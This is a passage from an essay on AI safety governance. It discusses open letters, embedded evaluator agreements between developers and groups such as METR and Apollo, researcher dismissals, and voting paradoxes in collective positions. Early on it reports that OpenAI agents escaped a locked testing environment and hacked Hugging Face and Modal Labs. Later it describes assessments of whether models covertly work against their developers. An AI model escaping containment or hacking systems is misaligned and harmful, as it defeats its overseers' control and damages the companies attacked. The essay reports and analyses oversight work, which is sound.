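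Alcoff was writing about race, gender and colonial power. The differences within AI safety are usually milder, but they still matter. When a developer's chief scientist describes what "safety researchers" want, officials will probably give it more weight than the same statement from an independent researcher on a six-month grant. The chief scientist's salary and shares also depend on the developer. A careful chief scientist who asked Alcoff's questions would say "safety researchers at my company" instead, or suggest that the officials call the independent researcher.

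### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest recent test of these ideas was the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, carried out the Hugging Face break-in and hacked a second company, Modal Labs (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

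The letter was one sentence long, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Its signatories asked Washington to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in the wording of MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems. The signatories wanted the means to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

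SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all of them at companies building frontier models. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and staff from Google, Meta and smaller companies such as Thinking Machines. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who founded Safe Superintelligence, also signed. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reported 1,273 "verified signatories" two days later. Willison (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August, and the total later reached 1,386.

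Signatures on open letters need to be verified because pranksters sign false names. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and it soon gathered false signatures, including one in the name of China's president, Xi Jinping. Verification can establish that a real employee signed, but not whether they work on safety or why they signed.

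Some of the audience took the letter to mean more than it did. CNN headlined its report *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) and wrote in the first sentence that staff were urging the government to slow the pace of development. The next paragraph correctly described the request for tools. Someone who saw only the headline would have wrongly believed that more than a thousand people were demanding a slowdown, which some of them may oppose.

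OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said in a statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that "at some point in the future" development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, together with other labs and the open-source community.

After that, two groups were using the same sentence to make different claims. The employees were saying that more than a thousand people who build these systems want a way to slow them down. The companies were stating corporate policy, and OpenAI also offered to help design the tools. An official could easily confuse the two claims and conclude that the employees backed whatever their companies proposed next. The employees had not agreed to that, and a signatory might want the government to design the tools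 because they don't trust their employer to do it.

The endorsements also make the signatures harder to interpret. Signing a letter that the chief executive has signed takes little courage, and some people may have found it awkward not to sign. In another staff letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept terms that Anthropic had refused, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Those employees were asking for something that went against what their companies seemed to want, so each signature is better evidence of what the signatory believed. But a letter with corporate support is more likely to get results, because the companies own the computers that any pacing scheme would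 have to monitor.

Under either reading, the letter did not come from the AI safety community. Everyone on the list worked for a developer, so it left out independent evaluators, advocates and funders. The verification also would not have excluded an engineer who had never worked on safety. At most, the letter represents a group that overlaps with the community.

### What a signature authorizes

Someone who signs an open letter agrees with its text, so the organisers may publish the name, count it and show the letter to officials. The signature does not give them permission to bargain, because bargaining means changing the terms or offering something in exchange for them.

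Suppose an official offers to fund research on how countries could verify a slowdown if the organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" publicly support a weak bill on AI testing. One signatory wants development to slow down this year, while another hopes nobody will ever use the tools for a slowdown but thinks it wise to have them. Both could sincerely sign the sentence and might well disagree about the bill. If the organisers accepted the offer in the signatories' name, they would be promising support that the signatories had never given.

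The earlier letters had the same limit in different forms. The 2023 pause letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures. If a developer had offered to stop for three months, nobody could have accepted on the signatories' behalf. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, published in May 2023, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did some prominent academics. Signing was easy because the statement asked nothing specific of anyone.

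"A Right to Warn about Advanced AI" (2024) was more useful to a negotiator. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, asked AI companies for four commitments, including a promise not to retaliate against staff who disclose risks publicly after other channels have failed. Anyone could compare a company's offer with that list. But a negotiator who wanted to give up one commitment to secure the other three would still have had to ask the signatories.

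These examples suggest that a vaguer text attracts more signatures but gives negotiators less to work with. "Pacing the Frontier" named a government and a task, but its single sentence did not say which tools to build, who would control them or when anyone should use them, all of which a negotiation would have to settle.

A letter could authorize more if it named two negotiators, the subjects they may discuss and a date on which their mandate ends. Fewer people would sign, but those who did would have given real permission. The organizers of a letter with verified signatures also have a list of known people they can contact, which the AI safety community as a whole lacks. They could send a draft agreement to everyone on it and ask for a yes or no. The resulting mandate would cover only the signatories, but its size would be clear.

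### Silence, numbers and famous names

People who prefer elections will object that silence is not consent, since most people never answer the claims that others make about them. They may be busy, afraid of annoying a donor or unaware of the claims. Saward and Montanaro can agree, because on their accounts a lack of protest counts only when people know about a claim and can easily reject it. Even then, the acceptance is provisional, because anyone can object later.

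This reply works fairly well for open letters, since a critic can read the text and publish an answer the same day. It works much less well for confidential negotiations, because colleagues cannot reject a claim they have never heard, and a developer may have acted on the deal by the time those colleagues find out. The view is therefore weakest for the agreements where representation matters most, unless the negotiators publish the terms before they sign.

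Signature counts also lack a denominator. The union ballot at the Apple shop in Cambridge had 88 eligible workers, so everyone could see that 17 votes was about 19% of them. Nobody has a comparable total for "Pacing the Frontier". Its 1,386 signatories would be about 14% of 10,000 frontier researchers, but less than 1% of 200,000 employees of every kind. The letter gained 252 signatures after the first day, but the count doesn't include people who saw it and declined to sign.

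Defenders of open letters can answer that a letter need not prove a majority. "More than a thousand employees of AI companies want these tools" is true however many employees didn't sign, and it is enough to refute anyone who tells Congress that only outsiders worry about the pace of development. This seems right as long as speakers claim only that number of supporters. The letter doesn't support the broader claim that "AI researchers want these tools", which tends to appear in headlines and speeches instead.

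Open letters also direct attention to the people who need it least. Notebookcheck named Amodei, Pachocki and Sutskever out of more than 1,290 signatories, and most reporters would have made a similar choice. Salkin's worry about entrenchment applies because each appearance by a famous signatory makes the next invitation more likely. Defenders reply that a group can have any number of informal representatives, so a famous speaker takes nobody's place. They add that a junior researcher whom officials would otherwise ignore gets a hearing by signing next to a chief scientist.

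That is only half true, because a group can have any number of spokespersons but a committee hearing has room for perhaps four witnesses. Powerful organisations can also correct the record more easily than individuals can. Willison noted that when another open letter, supporting models that anyone can download, appeared that summer without Anthropic's signature, Anthropic published its own position within three days. An unknown researcher who disagrees with a famous one has no such platform. Famous signatories could partly make up for this by making room for others, as Cameron did. For instance, they could send a less-known colleague to testify, though the committee might then prefer to wait for the famous signatory.

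## The view that expertise and independence are enough

According to the third view, competence and independence are enough for the people who deal with AI developers about safety. Similarly, an engineer who inspects a bridge must understand how steel fails and have no reason to hide what she finds, such as shares in the company that built the bridge, but she does not need votes from the people who drive over it.

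The case is strongest for evaluators, because they mostly report facts, which don't depend on a vote. Elections could make their reports less accurate, because an evaluator who needed votes from a field where many people worry about AI would have a reason to exaggerate the dangers, just as a developer's employee may have a reason to play them down. Many countries appoint judges instead of electing them because of a similar worry.

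This view also avoids the hardest problems of the other two, because nobody has to draw up a list of voters or work out whether silence means consent. An evaluator who tells a senator "we tested this model for four weeks, and this is what we found" makes no claim about what anyone else in the field thinks.

Anthropic chooses its evaluators by similar criteria. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong, and independence, which rules out holding equity in the company. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company adds that evaluators need access to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Evaluators can acquire expertise and turn down shares on their own, but only the developer can give them access and permission to publish confidential findings, so even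 evaluators who only want to report the truth have to negotiate first.

### Judging power instead of representation

In *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014), the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein gives a broader reason to stop asking who chose an organisation. She argues that large aid and advocacy organisations often aren't acting as representatives, and that people should judge them by whether they misuse their power. She therefore thinks the complaint that nobody elected Oxfam is irrelevant, whereas Montanaro answers it by saying that unelected organisations can sometimes be legitimate representatives.

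The two standards can lead to different verdicts. Suppose an evaluation group persuades a developer to make it the only outside assessor and to turn its rivals away. The group never claimed to speak for its rivals, so it has not misrepresented them, but it has misused its position. Another group that nobody chose might use the same position well, by publishing its terms and correcting officials who mistake it for the field's representative. Under Rubenstein's approach, the main question in the invented case would be whether the three researchers had been careless with their influence, rather than whether colleagues had authorized them. They probably were careless if they could have guessed how the developer would use their endorsement.

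This standard has the advantage of requiring more of those who have more power. An organisation whose approval can reassure a legislature would owe other people much more than a researcher with a little-read blog would. The standard also applies to a group that sincerely denies representing anyone.

Defenders of elections can ask who decides whether a group has misused its power. If the group decides, the standard is too easy to meet, and if the people affected decide, someone has to identify them, which was the difficulty with elections. The second problem is less serious than it looks, because the people affected can be identified after the harm. A driver has to answer to a pedestrian she injures, although she never represented him and nobody defined a constituency of pedestrians beforehand. An evaluator could similarly have to answer to the colleagues its agreement harmed. But they can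 complain only after the harm, and only if they know what the evaluator agreed to.

### Why evaluators may still need permission

Expertise helps less in deciding how much secrecy to accept in return for evidence. One competent evaluator might accept heavy redactions in the published report to see a model's training records, while another might refuse because readers could not check the conclusions. They could agree on every technical question and still disagree about whether the access is worth the secrecy.

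Each choice also affects evaluators who had no part in it. If a respected group lets a developer approve every interview with its staff, the developer can tell the next group that this is the usual arrangement. That group may be smaller, less well known and more desperate for access, and it will look unreasonable if it refuses. If it accepts, the developer will have two examples to show the third group. A developer can do this without bad intentions, since its lawyers will naturally start from the last contract.

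Outside evaluation of AI had few settled customs in the autumn of 2026, so every agreement could shape what came after it.

### The September pledges and the evaluators' letter

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to advance their models more slowly, and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan, Clubic reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) later compared that promise with what OpenAI delivered.

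Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence" (Reuters). Both companies were making statements of intent, which left a lot open. For example, a new recruit and a head of safety are both employees, but they can see very different things.

Six days after the pledges, a group of evaluators tried to fill in the details in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its more than 100 signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, both known for warning about catastrophic risks, and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, who is better known for work on bias. The signatories set five conditions that they considered the minimum for a credible arrangement.

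The first condition is independence. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. A developer should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find, but it can pay them a fixed fee.

The second condition asks developers to bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them reveal where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Under the third, evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access. They should be able to speak to the company's board without anyone filtering what they say. The company may redact reports only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as critical intellectual property, customers, privacy and public safety.

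The fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, for unflattering conclusions. The fifth gives them the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and lets them speak privately with relevant staff. It allows exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

More than a hundred people with relevant knowledge had written down acceptable terms before the main agreements were public, which is more than most AI safety negotiators can point to. But the signatories did not appoint anyone to bargain for these terms or promise to turn down a worse offer. They signed in a personal capacity, so their signatures did not commit even the organisations they led. Jacob Steinhardt, chief executive of the evaluation group Transluce, signed the letter, as did a member of METR's policy staff. Transluce and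 METR later reached agreements with OpenAI.

On 22 September, OpenAI published its own list of four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Delay can protect the public when a finding would help someone misuse a model, but it also lets the company announce a fix before the public learns of the problem. OpenAI also wanted to agree on scope and access with assessors before testing began. This makes an assessment easier to plan and secure, but an evaluator who finds an unexpected problem may have to ask permission to pursue it.

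### The dismissals at OpenAI

While these talks were under way, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company confirmed the dismissals on 1 October, saying the researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reported an allegation that they had shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in (KJZZ).

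Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced posts in which he wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He added that nobody told him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to follow its AI agents' reasoning.

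Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators and said their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

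OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. The company denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also said it was completing contracts with outside assessors and would announce them within weeks.

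People outside the company cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has not shown what the three disclosed, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private and did not want a public exchange. The researchers cannot prove what their managers were thinking. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that the company would have overlooked in someone less troublesome.

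The dismissals could affect evaluators even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. An outside assessor has a few weeks or months to understand a company with thousands of staff, and depends on employees to explain where the problems are. Employees who think a careless conversation could get them fired will probably say less. The signatories of the September letter asked for private conversations with staff, but their condition on retaliation would protect only the evaluators, not the employees who speak frankly to them.

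### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, two people told Reuters. Three days later, another source said that Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted. The companies were mainly worried about trade secrets. They had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Because experienced evaluators are scarce, the second restriction would leave fewer of them available to each company.

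METR published its own proposal on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced the agreement with METR the next day.

Under the terms of METR's agreement with Anthropic, which Reuters reported, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

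According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it generally tries to share such details when they really matter. In return, the team accepted binding confidentiality rules. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's material.

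Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit working on biological risks, is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. Anthropic said it would consider moving SecureBio up after its current review.

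It makes sense to trust METR with more, since it had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. But the tiers make it hard for a new evaluator to show its independence. The best way to do that is to publish something the company dislikes, and an evaluator in the lowest tier needs the company's approval to do so. Readers of a favourable report from that tier cannot tell whether the evaluator found no problems or found some and could not get approval to publish them.

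METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, examined the company's claims about AI systems that speed up AI research. METR drew on a private version of the report and other confidential data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether there were redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information.

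This is some evidence that the arrangement works, because an evaluator anxious to please would have left out the point about the threshold. The evidence is not very strong, since METR agreed with the company on the more important question. A finding that Anthropic should delay a profitable model would be a much harder test of the arrangement.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pact that six companies had signed in September. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors would get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and discussions with the staff responsible, depending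 on what each evaluation needed.

The four agreements differ considerably. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions and whether the company would notice. They will publish two reports. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project to find out how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

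In the first of two planned assessments, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI says METR can set its own priorities within that run (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October (Mother Jones).

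Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models and will help OpenAI find and correct problems during training. It will publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

The table compares these agreements, and Anthropic's agreement with METR, against the five conditions in the September letter. A protection marked "Unknown" may still exist. For instance, OpenAI's protocols also have provisions on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes, which may cover some of the gaps.

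| Condition in the letter | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | METR takes no payment for risk assessments; Anthropic has no veto | METR takes no payment for risk assessments; editorial control unknown | OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable; payment unknown | Payment and editorial control unknown | Payment and editorial control unknown |
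| Several evaluators, free to disagree openly | SecureBio and Accenture also work with Anthropic; METR has published a partial disagreement | One of four evaluators; freedom to disagree openly unknown | One of four evaluators; Apollo will publish its own conclusions | One of four evaluators; freedom to disagree openly unknown | One of four evaluators; freedom to disagree openly unknown |
| Transparency and contact with the board | No approval needed to publish; METR may question redactions; contact with the board unknown | Publication after redactions; contact with the board unknown | Two reports after redactions; limits on using what employees say; contact with the board unknown | Publication after redactions; contact with the board unknown | Some findings after redactions; contact with the board unknown |
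| Protection from retaliation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Access like a senior employee's | Close to it, without model architecture or privileged legal material | One training run in the first phase; less than METR proposed | Selected models and data; OpenAI chooses the staff | Models, documents and staff that OpenAI has approved | "Deep access" of unknown extent |
| Main accounts | Reuters, Anthropic | Mowshowitz, Mother Jones | Mowshowitz, Mother Jones | Transluce, Mother Jones | ITPro, Mother Jones |

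Anthropic's agreement comes closest to what the letter asked for, but it excludes model architecture, which goes beyond the exceptions the signatories allowed. For all five agreements, the largest gap in public knowledge is whether they protect evaluators from retaliation. An evaluator with excellent access still has reason to be cautious if the company can end the arrangement after an embarrassing report.

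### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI's terms fell well short of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages. She asked people to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with colleagues on an approved list.

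Korbak also objected, writing that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors had the same access as employees, instead of coming in to do a specific job. In his view, Altman's September promise had been an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessors' teams, and that it sets different terms for different groups. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

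OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can use a formal process to get company statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

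The rules on conversations show how much these terms differ from ordinary employment. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

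Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a worrying test result. If Apollo finds the result in the records, it can report the result, subject to redaction. If it finds no record and OpenAI will not confirm the story, readers will learn that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim, but perhaps not what the claim was. The rule has a fair purpose, since employees can be mistaken or bear a grudge, but it gives OpenAI considerable control over evidence that exists only in people's memories. An engineer who remembers what happened in October may also decide not to approach Apollo.

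The critics are right that these terms give assessors less access than employees have. It is less certain that OpenAI has broken its promise, because Altman did not give a date and the company calls the agreements a first phase. Mowshowitz thought people should welcome the agreements and also say plainly that they do not meet the September commitment. He found it telling that OpenAI cited the White House Accord but not Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI could settle the matter by saying when, if ever, assessors will get the access Altman described.

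The evaluators still had reasons to accept the terms. They and OpenAI presented the projects as collaborations that could lead to stronger shared standards, and Transluce said its pilot would provide independent insights to the company and the public. Apollo secured the right to say which questions it could not assess, so readers can discount its conclusions accordingly. Evaluators who refused would have had no legal right to better terms and might have been left with no access.

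METR's history offers some support for accepting limited access and asking for more later, since it went from confidential pilots in 2023 to publishing its conclusions about Anthropic without approval. But patience may not explain the change, because the larger concessions came after the Hugging Face break-in had frightened the public and politicians. Evaluators who had refused weak terms until then might have done just as well.

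### Money, friends and independence

Evaluators can take no money from a company and still depend on it in other ways. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and is funded by individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, not by AI companies. These funders may have their own preferences, but they do not lose money when METR criticises a model.

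Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. With a partnership of that size, Accenture does not meet the September letter's condition on other significant commercial business. Its staff may do honest work, but a harsh report could damage a relationship that is valuable to both companies.

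METR's social ties to developers are harder to assess than its accounts. Its founder, Beth Barnes, and Christiano both used to work at OpenAI. In 2022, Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which then included METR, received about $1.5 million in grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister.

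None of this shows that METR has softened a finding. Former employees of a developer know how such companies operate and which questions to ask, and Karnofsky's marriage does not give METR's staff a stake in Anthropic. But people often find it harder to embarrass friends than strangers, and a disclosure policy deals better with money than with friendship. An evaluator who knows people at the company may also be unable to hand the work to a colleague who doesn't, because the field is so small.

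The usual remedy for one kind of dependence can make another worse. A large consulting firm's staff probably have fewer old friends in AI safety than METR's do, but the firm has far more business to lose. Using several evaluators with different ties, as the September signatories proposed, seems better than searching for an evaluator with no ties. If METR and Accenture independently reached the same conclusion about a model, friendships or business interests would not easily explain their agreement.

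Some critics doubt that any private arrangement can provide enough independence. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, argued in the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* that outside evaluators hired by AI companies could be vulnerable to undue pressure. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the bank examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for the government, so a bank can't fire them if it objects to a report.

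### When one evaluator's terms become everyone's

OpenAI plans to share what it learns from its pilots to "help establish best practices for effective embedded assessments across the industry". If that happens, terms that four organisations accepted in the autumn of 2026 could apply to evaluators who had no say in them. For example, OpenAI's rule about employees' statements could become a standard clause because Apollo agreed to it once.

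Precedents can also improve terms. OpenAI made its September pledge in response to Anthropic's, and evaluators can now cite METR's right to publish without approval when another developer refuses them the same right. Later terms therefore depend largely on which agreement becomes the model, and the developers, who write most of the contracts, have more influence over that than any single evaluator.

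Someone who thinks expertise is enough can reply that a competent and independent evaluator would refuse terms that made its work unreliable. That is probably true of the worst terms, but other terms are tolerable for one group and damaging for others. METR can accept a slow redaction process because it has a strong reputation and donors who will keep paying its staff. A new group with six months of funding might have to close before its first report appeared. If METR thought mainly about its own project, it could agree to such a process without being incompetent or biased.

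By Rubenstein's standard, a powerful evaluator should avoid using its position in ways that leave weaker ones worse off. METR, Apollo and Transluce could do this without an election. Before agreeing to a clause that a developer is likely to reuse, they could send its wording, without any company secrets, to other evaluators and ask whether those evaluators could work under it. They could also insist on a term stating that the agreement sets no standard for anyone else. The other evaluators would be approving only the terms they might inherit, so each group would remain free to reach its own findings. A developer might refuse to let anyone circulate a draft clause, but the evaluators negotiating it would then at least know that they were deciding for others without asking them.

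## The view that no group can speak for the community

On the fourth view, METR, Apollo and everyone else should bargain only for themselves, and should say so whenever an official or a developer assumes otherwise. Some who hold this view think the AI safety community has no common position to represent, while others think nobody should bargain with AI companies at all. Critics outside the field object that a small group of specialists has no standing to speak for the public. Each objection could be right even if the others are wrong, so each needs its own answer.

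### How majorities can contradict each other

Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that asking a community's members and counting their answers can fail to establish the community's position, even when each member's answers are consistent.

Suppose a developer offers access to its models in return for an endorsement, and 90 researchers have to decide whether to accept. They all agree that the deal is worth endorsing only if the developer will keep its promise and the access would reduce risk. But they split into three groups of 30 over whether those two things are true.

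| Group | Will the developer keep its promise? | Would the access reduce risk? | Endorse the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 supporters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30 who doubt the access | Yes | No | No |
| 30 who doubt the promise | No | Yes | No |
| Majority of all 90 | Yes, 60 to 30 | Yes, 60 to 30 | No, 60 to 30 |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each researcher's own answers are consistent. Most of the 90 researchers trust the promise and most expect the access to help, but only 30 believe both, so the deal loses by two to one. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

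The developer could truthfully tell a legislature that two-thirds of these researchers trust it to keep its word and that two-thirds expect the access to make AI safer. Almost anyone who heard this would conclude that most of the researchers support the deal, but a critic could truthfully report that two-thirds reject it.

A different voting rule wouldn't solve the problem. List and Pettit considered every rule that works for any combination of consistent opinions, counts everyone equally and treats all statements alike. Under such a rule, if 60 supporters are enough to make one statement the group's view, 60 are enough for any other. In the example, exactly 60 people accept that the developer will keep its promise, 60 accept that the access would reduce risk, and 60 accept that these are not both true. The group therefore has to adopt all three statements or none. If it adopts all three,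 it contradicts itself. If it adopts none and must still take a side on every question, it denies that the developer will keep its promise while affirming both that the developer will keep it and that the access would reduce risk.

A group can avoid inconsistency by taking no position on some questions. If these 90 researchers adopted only statements that more than two-thirds of them accept, they would have no collective view about the promise, the access or the deal. But that comes close to admitting that there is nothing to represent.

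### How the order of votes can decide the result

The Marquis de Condorcet described a related problem in 1785 that can arise when a group has at least three options. Suppose 90 researchers can sign a developer's deal, hold out for a law or call for a halt to development. Thirty of them like the deal best, then the law, then a halt, which they consider unrealistic. Another thirty want the law most and the deal least, because a weak deal would give legislators an excuse to do nothing. The remaining thirty want a halt most but prefer the deal to the law, because waiting for a law could leave the models unexamined for years.

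If they vote between the deal and the law, the deal wins 60 to 30. The law beats a halt 60 to 30, and a halt beats the deal 60 to 30. Whichever option a negotiator chooses on their behalf, 60 of the 90 would have preferred another.

The team that runs the vote can therefore choose the result by choosing the order:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law or halt | Law, 60 to 30 | Law or deal | Deal, 60 to 30 |
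| Deal or halt | Halt, 60 to 30 | Halt or law | Law, 60 to 30 |
| Deal or law | Deal, 60 to 30 | Deal or halt | Halt, 60 to 30 |

The option that enters the voting last wins. A team that wanted to sign the deal could therefore get that result, while counting every vote accurately, by first asking its colleagues to choose between a law and a halt, and then asking them to choose between the winner and the deal.

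Voters who know the order of the votes beforehand can vote tactically. If the first vote is between the law and the halt, the thirty who most want a law can see that it would then lose to the deal, which they like least. They would do better to vote for the halt, which would go on to beat the deal. Tactical voting changes the result, but each order still produces a different winner.

A negotiator can get the same effect by asking a single question. If the question were "Would you rather sign this deal than wait for a law?", 60 people would say yes, but the result would not show that 60 people also preferred a halt to the deal.

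However, such cycles need an unusual mix of opinions. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that they cannot occur if the options lie along a line and everyone prefers options closer to their favourite. Here the line runs from the deal, which is the mildest option, through the law to the halt, which is the strictest. The thirty who want a halt break the pattern because they prefer both ends of the line to the middle. If they ranked the law second, the law would beat both alternatives.

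American voters may be closer to Black's pattern. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, a majority supported measures for the safe deployment of AI over an outright ban or a laissez-faire approach. The discursive dilemma is probably the more common problem in AI safety, since it only requires people to reject the same deal for different reasons.

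### What surveys of the field have found

Recent surveys cover related questions, but none of those described here had researchers rank a deal, a law and a halt. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an event for leaders in the field, answered questions about risks and priorities. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to make them public, but does not give a response rate.

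The surveyed leaders' estimates of the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. Someone at 5% might accept a modest deal that someone at 95% would consider a distraction. Respondents could also pick up to three kinds of work that most needed more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy were among the most popular, while only 15% chose technical safety research. These leaders seem to want more pressure on both companies and governments, but they did not have to choose between the two. One respondent wanted a separate category for a slowdown, pause or moratorium, and much more support for it than it gets now.

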